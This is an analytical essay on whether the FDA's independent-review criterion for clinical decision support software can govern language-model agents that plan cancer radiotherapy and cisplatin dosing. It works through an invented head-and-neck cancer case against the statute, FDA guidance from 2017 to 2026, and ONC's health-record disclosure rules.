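# Whether the FDA's independent-review test can govern AI agents that plan treatment

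## The exemption, the agent and a worked case

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some CDS software as medical devices. Other CDS software is outside FDA's authority because Congress removed it from the legal definition of a device in December 2016. One of the conditions for this exemption is that the maker must intend the software to let a health care professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. It is an open question whether that condition can govern a much newer product, a language-model agent that outlines a tumour on a scan, looks up a guideline, works out doses and gives the clinician one finished treatment plan.

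FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body by other than chemical means. Software can fit this definition without hardware. Whether a product is a device depends largely on its intended use, meaning its general purpose.

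The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) sets out the duties that come with device status. All device makers must report adverse events, register their establishments and follow quality-system rules. Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker generally has to show FDA that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A high-risk device needs full premarket approval, with clinical evidence. Most low-risk devices go on sale without prior FDA review, so device status does not always mean that the agency has examined the product. Even so, by its own count, FDA has authorised roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices for marketing.

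An exempt product carries none of these duties. A hospital can buy it and a doctor can act on its advice even though FDA has never reviewed it, which leaves the doctor to catch a bad recommendation. In that sense, the independent-review condition substitutes for FDA review. The exemption has also widened recently. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, interprets the guidance that FDA updated in January 2026 as allowing more products onto the market without premarket review.

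### The four criteria and two meanings of "govern"

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. Its single sentence sets four conditions, which FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), numbers as follows.

- Criterion 1: the maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals, such as a heart monitor.
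- Criterion 2: the maker intends the software to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
- Criterion 3: the maker intends the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Criterion 4: the maker intends the software to enable that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

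FDA calls software that meets all four criteria non-device CDS. Criterion 4 is the independent-review test. FDA can also decline to enforce device requirements against a product that is legally a device. This is called enforcement discretion, and the statute expressly preserves it.

A legal test can "govern" an agent by deciding whether FDA regulates it or by setting a standard that makes its plans safe to approve. Showing that the independent-review test can do one does not show that it can do the other. For the first purpose, Criterion 4 classifies products as device or non-device CDS according to what their makers intend and disclose. An oncologist with a plan on the screen needs to know whether the material there would let a competent reader notice a wrong dose, which the product's legal status does not settle.

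Whether software is exempt and whether a clinician can catch errors in its plans are separate questions. Software must meet all four criteria, so failing any of the other three ends the exemption however well a clinician can review the output. The clinician will still have to judge the regulated product's plans. A product could also make every disclosure the FDA recommends and still produce plans whose errors a careful reader would miss.

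Congress appears to have had safety in mind as well as classification. The statute allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return an exempt function to device regulation, by published order, after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the Secretary must consider the likelihood and severity of harm and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the recommendation. The law therefore treats clinician review as relevant to patient safety, though it does not specify how thorough the review must be.

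### What an agent does that an alert does not

Most of the software first called clinical decision support does one thing at a time. A rule-based alert pairs a condition with a message. One example in FDA's guidance warns a prescriber that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart and circulation drug that can narrow the airways. A prediction model is less transparent because its rule comes from data and may be hard to put into words, but it still turns a set of inputs into one output. Another FDA example estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and one blood test result.

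An agent is a language model that plans steps and carries them out by calling software tools in a loop. The model receives a goal and the material gathered so far, then writes a call to a tool, such as a request for the patient's latest kidney test. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then chooses another call or decides it has enough to write an answer. The trace is the stored record of the calls, inputs, outputs and the model's written reasoning.

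In their July 2026 opinion article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic sort an agent's functions into planning, action, reflection and memory. Planning breaks a goal into steps, and action carries them out through tools. Reflection checks the agent's own work, for example by flagging missing data, and memory keeps earlier context available. Their example is an agent told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (treatment to prevent blood clots). The agent retrieves guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule. Previously, this took several separate programs, or a person going from one to the next.

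The loop lets an agent build a chained plan, in which later tool calls use the results of earlier ones, so a recommendation may depend on intermediate results that the clinician never looked at. Dinc and Ardic argue that medical agents often fail in their workflow, by using a tool inappropriately or not reporting an ambiguity, rather than through an isolated prediction error. This is their judgement, not a measured result, but it seems plausible because an agent, unlike an alert, has a workflow in which such errors can occur.

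The language model does only part of the work in the chain. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), a review largely from the Mayo Clinic, describes clinical systems that keep deterministic steps, such as comparing a dose with a fixed limit, separate from text generation. The model then reports a result that another program calculated, which makes invented numbers less likely. The model may still choose which calculation to run, and on what inputs.

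### The patient and his treatment

Radiotherapy for cancer makes a good test case because its planning already uses a series of specialised programs and ends in a document that a doctor approves. The patient, who is invented, is a 65-year-old man. He weighs 70 kg, is 170 cm tall and has locally advanced squamous cell carcinoma of the head and neck, a cancer of the lining of the mouth or throat that has grown or spread nearby without reaching distant organs. He will have radiation and the drug cisplatin together, without surgery. According to *Risk Stratification in HPV-Associated Oropharyngeal Cancer*, cisplatin's role in this combination is to make tumour cells more sensitive to radiation.

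One gray (Gy) of absorbed radiation is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. Doctors divide the total dose into daily portions called fractions, which gives healthy tissue time to repair itself between sessions. This patient's prescription is 70 Gy in 35 fractions of 2 Gy, which takes seven weeks at one session a day, five days a week. These figures are conventional. All the patients in *Association of low adherence to weekly cisplatin with outcomes in patients*, treated at one US cancer centre, received 69.96 to 70 Gy in 33 to 35 fractions. *Prognostic Value of Masseter Muscle Index, Masseter Radiodensity, and the Global Immune-Nutrition-Inflammation*, a study of 146 people with cancer of the larynx, records fractions of exactly 2 Gy for 76 of them and a median of 48 days between the first session and the last.

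The full 70 Gy goes only to the visible tumour and the lymph nodes it has invaded. Areas that may contain a few unseen cancer cells get less. Under the protocol in *Mandibular Radiation Dose Modifies the Association Between Post-Chemoradiotherapy Dental Extraction Timing*, a paper on cancer of the upper throat behind the nose, these lower-risk areas received 59.4 Gy or 54 Gy over the same 33 sessions as the tumour.

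For the drug, the case uses 100 mg of cisplatin per square metre of body surface, which *A multicenter randomized phase III trial of weekly cisplatin chemoradiotherapy versus radiotherapy* gives as the standard with radiation for this disease. Nobody measures a patient's skin. Clinics estimate the area from height and weight, often with the Mosteller formula:

surface area (m²) = √(height in cm × weight in kg ÷ 3,600)

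This man's body surface area is √(170 × 70 ÷ 3,600), or about 1.82 m², so a single dose is about 182 mg. In the cohort of *Cancer stem cell biomarkers in locally advanced head and neck squamous cell*, whose patients had already had surgery, doctors gave the same dose per square metre on days 1, 22 and 43, and replaced cisplatin with a related drug, carboplatin, if hearing or kidney function suffered. This case uses the same three dates, for a total of about 545 mg. There is also a gentler weekly regimen of 40 mg per square metre, which for him would be about 73 mg per dose. An agent therefore has to choose between regimens before it can calculate a cisplatin dose.

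### Contours, limits and the seven steps

Radiation planning for the head and neck starts from a CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices. A person or program draws a line, called a contour, around the tumour and around each organ that needs protection. Drawing contours is also called segmentation. The planning software uses them to determine which points in the body belong to the target and which belong to an organ such as the spinal cord.

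An organ limit is a ceiling on the dose that a healthy structure may receive. Some limits apply to the highest dose anywhere in the organ. This is the usual concern for the spinal cord, because damage at one level can disrupt function everywhere below it. Others apply to the average dose, as for the salivary glands, which can lose part of their tissue and still work. The plan optimiser takes the prescription and the limits as weighted objectives and searches for beam settings whose combined dose meets them as closely as possible. It often cannot satisfy all of them, so the weights affect which ones the plan misses and by how much.

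Planners judge the result largely from a dose-volume histogram, which has one curve for each contoured structure. The curve shows, for every dose D, the percentage of the structure's volume that receives D or more. If the curve for a salivary gland passes through 40 per cent at 30 Gy, 40 per cent of the gland gets at least 30 Gy. A good plan keeps the tumour's curve near 100 per cent up to the prescribed dose and makes the organs' curves fall at low doses. The curve does not show where inside the organ the high dose lies, and the planning software computes it from the contour, even if the organ's true edge is elsewhere.

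The agent in the case carries out seven steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What it draws on | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the patient's record | Notes, reports, test results | Diagnosis, stage, height, weight, kidney function, hearing |
| 2 | Contours the tumour and organs on CT | The scan; tumour site from step 1 | Outlines of targets and organs |
| 3 | Retrieves the guideline | Diagnosis and stage from step 1 | Passages on radiation and drug treatment |
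| 4 | Sets the prescription (70 Gy in 35 fractions) and the organ limits | Steps 1, 2 and 3 | Objectives for the optimiser |
| 5 | Runs the plan optimiser | Contours from step 2; objectives from step 4 | Dose distribution and dose-volume histograms |
| 6 | Calculates the cisplatin dose | Height, weight and test results from step 1; regimen from step 3 | About 182 mg for each of three doses |
| 7 | Writes one plan | All earlier steps | A document for the oncologist to approve |

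Developers have already built much of this. *RadOnc-Agent* (2026) presents a radiotherapy system with 17 core functions. One drafts planning instructions from the diagnosis, the prescription and retrieved guidance, and another adjusts planning objectives as the planning software responds. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) covers the same part of the body but uses protons instead of X-rays. One of its agents reads the maximum, minimum and mean dose to a named structure. Another can rerun the optimiser, add dose constraints and change the prescription dose for a target. The agent version of step 2 is less settled. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of contouring methods, describes a possible future workflow in which an agent would read the scan and the record, look up the relevant guideline and instruct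 a segmentation model accordingly. People would then supervise the workflow and verify its output instead of operating the contouring models.

In the worked case, that human is the oncologist, who receives the document from step 7 and must approve it, change it or send it back before treatment starts. The trace of the other six steps is stored, and the maker decides how much of it appears beside the plan and in what form.

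## What the US statute and FDA's guidance say

The maker of the agent in the worked case chooses what the oncologist sees alongside the finished plan. That choice matters legally because Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends the clinician to be able to do.

### The wording of Criterion 4

Section 520(o)(1)(E), as published on the federal government's govinfo site, exempts a "software function" whose maker intends it for certain purposes, the last of which is "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations". A "so that" clause gives the aim of this review: the maker must not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on any of the recommendations when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

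Both clauses concern intent. The provision requires that the software be intended to make review possible, not that the review happen. Suppose a hospital's oncologists approve every plan within a minute of opening it. Their haste does not by itself turn the product into a device if the maker designed the software and its labelling so that they could have examined the basis for each plan. An experienced oncologist might also work out for herself why an agent chose a certain dose, but that would not satisfy the provision if the maker had given her nothing to review. The provision does not require anyone to count how often clinicians open the supporting material or how many mistakes they catch. Actual use could still be evidence of the maker's real intent, for instance if its sales staff promoted one-minute approvals.

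The words "so that" join the two clauses. On the most natural reading, a maker that only printed a warning against relying on the software would fail the test, because it would have disclaimed reliance without enabling review.

The section defines neither "independently" nor "basis". In the worked case, the basis for the cisplatin dose of about 182 mg could be just the guideline that recommends 100 mg per square metre and the formula for body surface area. It could also include the height and weight that the agent took from the record, and the agent's reason for preferring three large doses to the weekly regimen. The oncologist can confirm that the method is sound with the guideline and formula alone, but she needs the patient's height and weight to redo the calculation and notice a weight from the wrong visit.

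FDA takes "independently" to mean that clinicians apply their own judgement to material the software supplies. The word could also mean without any help from the software, but nearly all of FDA's advice on Criterion 4 concerns information that the maker should provide.

"Rely primarily" allows some reliance, but neither the statute nor the guidance gives a measure of how much is too much. FDA does contrast primary reliance on the software with reliance on the clinician's own judgement. The word "any" may matter more for an agent, because a chained plan can contain a radiation prescription, a set of organ limits and a drug dose, and the statute covers reliance on any one of them. A maker could explain the drug dose fully and still fail the test because it expects the oncologist to take the organ limits on trust.

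### Products with several functions, and orders that end an exemption

The exemption applies to individual functions, and one product can have several. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA may not regulate an exempt function as a device merely because it comes in the same product as a device function. But when FDA assesses the safety and effectiveness of the device function, it may consider how the exempt function affects the device function. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out its policy on such products.

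If the guideline search in the worked case were exempt and the plan optimiser were a device, FDA could examine how an outdated dose limit from the search affects the optimiser's plan. The provision does not cover the reverse case, in which an exempt function uses a device's output, such as a drug recommendation that depends on a tumour measurement. In a chained plan, results can pass in both directions. The section also has no rule for deciding where one function ends and the next begins when a language model chooses the order of the tool calls.

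Under section 520(o)(3), the Secretary of Health and Human Services can end an exemption after finding that serious harm is reasonably likely. This power covers exempt decision support software, electronic patient records, and software that stores or displays test results. Before issuing the final order that removes the exemption, the Secretary must publish a proposed order in the Federal Register, with the reasons and evidence for the finding, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

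Besides the likelihood and severity of harm and the clinician's opportunity for review, the Secretary must consider how far the maker intends the function to support clinical judgement, and who will use it and where. The review factor is worded differently from Criterion 4. It requires a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis, which depends on working conditions as well as design. A product could therefore satisfy Criterion 4 because its maker intended to enable review, and later lose its exemption partly because clinicians had no realistic chance to review the basis.

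FDA would have difficulty finding the evidence, because makers of exempt software have no duty to report adverse events to it. The agency would have to learn of injuries from hospitals, researchers or the press. Congress asked for periodic study of the subject, and FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) is one result. Such a report can reveal a pattern of harm, but it does not replace ongoing incident reports about a specific product.

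Section 520(o)(4) also preserves FDA's power to regulate software that meets the statutory criteria for class III, the highest-risk class of device, even if the software would otherwise qualify for the exemption. Three weeks after the President signed the law, the law firm Akin Gump advised clients in *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) that FDA kept several ways to apply device requirements to exempted software. It also warned that many decision-support functions could still be regulated.

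### From the first draft to the 2022 guidance

FDAnews' early article *Software exclusions, breakthrough devices featured in 21st Century Cures Act* quotes attorney Jeffrey Shapiro of Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who welcomed the software exclusions but was unsure how FDA would apply the one for decision support.

In its first draft guidance, published in December 2017, FDA interpreted independent review strictly, saying that users should be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. A clinician could do this for a drug-interaction alert by looking up the two drugs, but no clinician could work out by hand the dose distribution that an optimiser produces for a radiotherapy plan.

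FDA's second draft, issued on 27 September 2019, added a risk-based policy. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the policy considered how significant the software's information was to the health care decision and how ill the patient was, two factors FDA borrowed from an international framework for medical software. The agency planned to exercise enforcement discretion over decision-support devices that only informed the management of non-serious conditions, such as software that used health records and environmental conditions to suggest possible allergens. A low-risk product could therefore fail one of the four criteria and still avoid device requirements in practice.

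The final guidance of 28 September 2022 did not mention that policy, and the law firm Akin Gump complained that makers could no longer tell whether FDA still followed it. *FDA latest twist on digital health oversight brings big shift* (2023), from the law firm Cooley, also treated the guidance as a change of course. Much of the change was in Criterion 3, which covers software for "supporting or providing recommendations". FDA now read those words to exclude software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output, directs the clinician to an action, or supports a time-critical decision. Software that produced a treatment plan for a particular patient therefore failed the criterion. Software that produced a risk score also failed, because FDA counted a probability of disease as a specific output.

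The agency's reason was automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. FDA argued that clinicians given a single answer are more likely to accept it uncritically, and less likely to look for other information, than clinicians given a list, and that urgency makes the bias worse. In the guidance, FDA cited one source for the point about single answers, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision systems, published by an aeronautics institute. That is weak support for a rule covering all of medicine, although the concern is reasonable.

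In February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group that includes software makers, petitioned FDA to rescind the guidance, arguing that it conflicted with the statute.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued a revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with one minor correction, deleting references to time-critical decisions that the 6 January version should have removed. The main differences from the 2022 version are as follows.

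| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific output or directive | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails Criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria |
| A risk score | Counts as a specific output and fails Criterion 3 | FDA lists a score for future cardiovascular events among its examples of enforcement discretion, but excludes a score for the next 24 hours |
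| Time-critical use | Fails both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Medical information under Criterion 2 | Information that clinicians normally exchange in a clinical conversation | Can include information they do not commonly discuss, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Explanation of the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", in detail that suits the user, which could include the logic or methods |
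| Quantity of information | No advice on overload | The most decision-relevant information should come first, with more detail available |

The first change matters most commercially, but FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer a device. The agency has only announced enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce device requirements for some of this software. It could reverse that policy by revising the guidance again, whereas removing a statutory exemption would require a finding of serious harm. The 2022 text already dropped the 2019 draft's version of enforcement discretion.

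The policy also requires that only one option be "clinically appropriate", which is a medical judgement. The guidance gives no procedure for establishing this in advance, so the maker decides first. If two treatments are reasonable and the software shows one as its specific output, the product fails Criterion 3 and falls outside the policy. FDA's examples include a recommended treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a clinician is to review, revise and finalise, but they exclude the same function if it also analyses brain scans.

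The 2026 text no longer contains the argument that a single answer encourages automation bias more than a list does. It keeps the definition of automation bias, the point about urgency and the reference to Cummings's 2004 paper. FDA therefore relaxed its treatment of single answers without identifying new evidence that clinicians handle them well. Because the policy applies only to software that otherwise meets the criteria, the independent-review test is now a more important safeguard. In 2022, a list of alternatives gave some protection against uncritical acceptance. Under the 2026 policy, a clinician may see only one answer and has to judge it using whatever the maker supplies to meet Criterion 4.

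Software for time-critical use still doesn't qualify for the exemption. It failed two criteria under FDA's 2022 guidance and now fails only one, but failing one is enough to disqualify it. That failure also rules out enforcement discretion for software that gives a single answer. FDA's reason is now that the clinician lacks time to review the basis for the software's recommendation.

### FDA's four recommendations for independent review

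FDA recommends that makers do four things to satisfy Criterion 4:

1. State the product's purpose or intended use, including the health care professionals who will use it and the patients it is for. FDA adds here that software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the criterion.
2. Identify the medical information that the software needs, and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality the data must have.
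3. Describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach, such as a statistical model or an expert panel, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether the data represent their own patients and where the software's performance is untested or variable.
4. Show, in the output, relevant information about the individual patient and anything else known or unknown that bears on the recommendation, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

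The first three items can go in the labelling. A maker can write them once for each version of the product, and a hospital can study them before buying it. Only the fourth has to appear in the output and change with each patient, so it is the most likely to expose an error in a particular plan. FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching facts in the record to the criteria in a practice guideline.

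Other parts of the guidance make these recommendations stricter. A maker should explain the basis for the software's recommendation even if the software is complex or the maker claims it is proprietary. The user should be able to identify and obtain the sources, including the date or version of a clinical guideline. The software should base its recommendation on information whose meaning the intended user can understand, and its inputs should not omit anything material.

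The intended user may not be a doctor, because FDA's definition of a health care professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists. An explanation that suits a radiation oncologist might therefore fail if the intended user is a technologist. The 2026 wording on matching the level of detail to the user is consistent with this, but it also gives makers more freedom to leave out the algorithm's logic.

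FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance has a rule about critical, time-sensitive tasks but no scale or threshold for automation, so a maker cannot tell from it whether seven automated steps are too many or whether an extra approval halfway through would help.

To avoid information overload, FDA advises makers to put the most decision-relevant information first and keep further detail available. For a simple alert, the choice of what to put first is fairly obvious. But an agent's trace may contain many intermediate results, and the maker has to decide before any patient arrives which ones the clinician will see without looking for them. If the maker chooses wrongly, the output may follow FDA's advice and still leave the decisive error in details the clinician never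 opens.

In its guidance, FDA says that developers may, in some cases, need usability testing to find out whether their implementation meets Criterion 4. This is the closest the guidance comes to a test with real users, and it does not prescribe a method or a pass mark. A usability test might show whether clinicians can find and understand the explanation. Learning whether they notice when the software is wrong would require a different experiment, with deliberate errors in the recommendations.

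These recommendations do not bind makers. In FDA guidance, "should" indicates advice unless the agency is citing a legal requirement. Makers may use another approach if it enables a professional to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. An agent's maker could, for instance, ask the oncologist to approve the contours and organ limits separately before the optimiser runs. This might enable review better than a long label, but the maker would have to defend the design under the statute without being able to rely on FDA's list. FDA's recommendations still matter in practice because they show when the agency is likely to treat a product as a device.

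### Does FDA's reading fit the statute?

Akin Gump objected that the 2022 guidance had abandoned the 2019 draft's approach, under which a low-risk product could expect lighter treatment. The FDA can defend the change using the statute's text. Congress left the severity of the illness and the harm from a wrong answer out of the four criteria, and put them instead in section 520(o)(3), on ending an exemption, and in the exception for class III software. A risk-based policy may be sensible, but it fits more naturally within enforcement discretion than within the meaning of the exemption.

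FDA's reading of Criterion 3 is harder to defend. In ordinary English, one recommendation is still a recommendation, and the provision does not require a list of options. In 2022 the agency argued that a specific output amounts to an instruction, and so replaces the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. But Congress dealt with excessive reliance separately, in Criterion 4. If a clinician can examine the basis for a single recommendation and reject it, Criterion 4 already addresses the danger FDA cited to narrow Criterion 3. In FDA's favour, the word "supporting" suggests that Congress wanted the clinician to make the decision, and a product that issues instructions fits poorly with that aim.

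The statute does not mention urgency either, but FDA has a stronger case here, at least since it removed urgency from Criterion 3. An explanation does little to enable independent review if nobody has time to read it. But the time needed for review varies with the recommendation, and a rule that excludes every critical, time-sensitive task ignores this. A doctor in an emergency department may check a drug allergy in seconds but need much longer to assess a predicted risk of sepsis.

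Courts may also defer to FDA less than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge would now have to find the best reading of section 520(o)(1)(E), with FDA's view as one argument among others. The 2026 guidance makes a lawsuit over that reading less likely for some products. FDA chose not to enforce against certain products that make single recommendations, without conceding that such recommendations satisfy Criterion 3, and a company that FDA leaves alone has little reason to sue.

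### Disclosure rules for certified health records

Separate federal rules have required explanations of some decision software, whether or not it is a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which like FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so developers have a strong reason to seek certification.

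ONC's HTI-1 rule added conditions for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. Since January 2025, certified software offering such a tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a health care blog. These cover the tool's developer and funding, intended purpose and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance, and maintenance plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026) explains that the disclosure duty covered tools that developers supplied as part of certified products. It would not necessarily cover an agent that a hospital bought separately.

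The attributes overlap with FDA's first three recommendations, on intended use, inputs, data and validation. Certification required them, while FDA's list is only advice. They were less relevant to FDA's fourth recommendation, because they describe the tool in general and not how it handled a particular patient. An oncologist could have read all 31 without learning that the agent had used an old weight for the patient.

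ONC is now removing these requirements. Its proposal, HTI-5, would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule eliminates 14 and revises seven. The final rule still removes both the source attributes, which ONC calls the AI "model card", and the risk-management duty. ONC announced the rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The HTI-1 duties end on 28 December.

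ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and give providers more choice. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the expected saving from the whole rule, of which the model card is only one part. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* noted that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

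The finding about clinicians bears on Criterion 4 because, if they seldom opened a general description of a tool while treating patients, they may not open the similar description that FDA recommends. Most public commenters opposed the removal, however, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and check the software. Before a purchase, a committee can spend a day on validation data, which a clinician usually cannot do while a patient waits.

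ONC's appeal to FDA works for software that is a device, but not for non-device CDS, which FDA cannot regulate as a device unless the government first ends the exemption. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for those tools. Makers seeking the exemption must still satisfy Criterion 4, but they don't have to file their explanation with either agency. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update.

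## How the US criteria apply to each step of the agent

The quality of the software's explanations matters for the exemption only if the software first meets Criteria 1 to 3. The agent in the worked case fails at step 2, when it outlines the tumour and organs on a CT scan. FDA counts a CT scan as a medical image, and it counts measuring an image, identifying normal or abnormal structures in it, and locating a suspected nodule as processing or analysing it. Outlining the tumour and organs is much the same task. This function therefore fails Criterion 1 and is a device, even if the software can justify every line it draws.

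### The seven steps

FDA classifies software by function, so the table treats each step as if a maker sold it as a separate product.

| Step | Criterion 1: no image or signal analysis | Criterion 2: medical information as input | Criterion 3: recommendations to a clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the record | Meets it, if it reads text and single test results | Meets it | Meets it, as a patient summary | Exempt if it also meets Criterion 4 |
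| 2. Contours the CT | Fails | Fails | Probably fails | Device |
| 3. Retrieves the guideline | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Exempt if it also meets Criterion 4 |
| 4. Sets the prescription and organ limits | Doubtful, because it uses the contours | Doubtful, for the same reason | Fails: one prescription, one set of limits | Device |
| 5. Runs the plan optimiser | Fails | Fails | Fails | Device |
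| 6. Calculates the cisplatin dose | Meets it | Meets it | Fails if it gives one dose; meets it if it lists regimens | Depends on what it displays |
| 7. Writes one plan | Fails, because the plan depends on the scan | Fails | Fails | Device |

A step usually meets both Criteria 1 and 2 or neither, because FDA reads both as descriptions of the software's inputs. The Criterion 3 entry for contouring is based on a comparison with software that builds 3D models from scans for planning bone or dental surgery. FDA says that such software gives a specific treatment directive, and contours play a similar part in planning radiation.

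Step 4 would be a device even if the agent worked only from text. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) lists products the agency regulates, including software that uses a patient's details to create a dosage plan for radiation therapy.

In practice the maker sells the finished plan, which closely matches the first of the 32 device examples in FDA's decision-support guidance. That example is software that uses CT or similar images to create an individual radiotherapy plan "for review by an HCP" (health care professional). According to FDA, this software fails Criteria 1, 2 and 3. The agency does not mention Criterion 4, and it tells readers to assume that the software in an example satisfies any criterion it does not mention. FDA therefore classified the software as a device even though the clinician could review the basis for the plan.

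This result would stand even if a court rejected FDA's contested reading of Criterion 3, because the statute itself names medical images in Criterion 1. The independent-review test therefore does not affect the agent's legal status in the worked case.

### Where FDA draws the line

FDA wrote pairs of examples for its 2026 policy on software that gives a single answer, in which one change turns a product it would not regulate into one it would. At a public briefing in March, two FDA digital health officials named the criterion that each changed version fails (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

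| FDA would leave this alone | FDA would regulate this version | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment plan for cognitive impairment, using diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences | Also analyses PET scans | 1 |
| A summary of a radiologist's findings, with one recommended diagnosis | Also reads or measures the image | 1 |
| The same summary | Uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources | 2 |
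| One antibiotic, chosen from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| One care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends pathways for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |

The pair of cognitive impairment examples is the most useful for a planning agent. In both, the software produces a treatment plan for a clinician to finalise, and only the input differs. FDA does not consider how much the scan contributes, so software that used it only to confirm a diagnosis already in the record would apparently fail too.

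The two radiology examples differ in whether the program works from text or images. A program can summarize a radiologist's findings and suggest a diagnosis without being a device, but it becomes one if it analyzes the image to check those findings. The opening for language models that AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reported is for programs that work from text. This distinction is a crude safety rule, because FDA regulates a program that can notice a lymph node the radiologist missed but may not regulate one that repeats the omission. But Congress wrote the exclusion for images into the statute, so FDA cannot waive it by reading Criterion 4 leniently.

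### Reading the report instead of the scan

A maker could try to limit its agent to text. Suppose the hospital already owns an FDA-cleared segmentation program that outlines the tumour and writes a short report giving the tumour's volume and its distance from the spinal cord. The agent reads only that report.

FDA's guidance supports this design. Results from a device generally count as medical information if the software uses them in a manner consistent with the device's FDA-required labelling. A radiology report and a summary of a legally marketed detection program's findings both qualify. One of FDA's examples of exempt software takes a patient's age, sex and radiologist's report of low bone density and lists options for follow-up. FDA also describes stroke tools that work from a radiologist's score or reported findings. It says these tools fail Criteria 3 and 4, which implies that reading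 the report did not breach Criterion 1.

FDA clearance of one program does not cover every program that uses its output. Software that detects an abnormal heart rhythm from a tracing fails Criterion 1 even when the tracing comes from an FDA-cleared device. Software that recommends drugs from a variant call file, which lists where a patient's genes differ from a reference sequence, also fails. But software that identifies drugs matching a specific mutation can be exempt if a clinician enters the mutation result from an authorised lung cancer test. The distinction seems to be between a finished clinical finding and data that still need interpreting.

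A tumour volume in a report is a finding, but a contour file, which holds the points of every outline on every slice, looks more like the gene file. The optimiser needs those contours, and it needs the scan to calculate how radiation passes through the patient's tissues. An agent confined to text could suggest a prescription or a drug but could not produce a dose distribution.

Besides reading, the agent in the worked case calls the segmentation program, chooses the scan and names the structures to outline. Under FDA's general software policy, software that connects to a device in order to control it or analyse its data is itself a device function, and control includes control of the connected device's function and modes. The policy's examples involve physical equipment, such as insulin pumps and blood pressure cuffs. Applying it to one program that calls another is a stretch, though a small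 one if the agent can rerun the segmentation with different settings. The objection doesn't apply to an agent that only finds a signed radiology report in the record.

The labelling could also defeat the argument. If it requires a clinician to check the outlines before anyone uses them for planning, an agent that passes them to the next step unchecked is not using the device as labelled.

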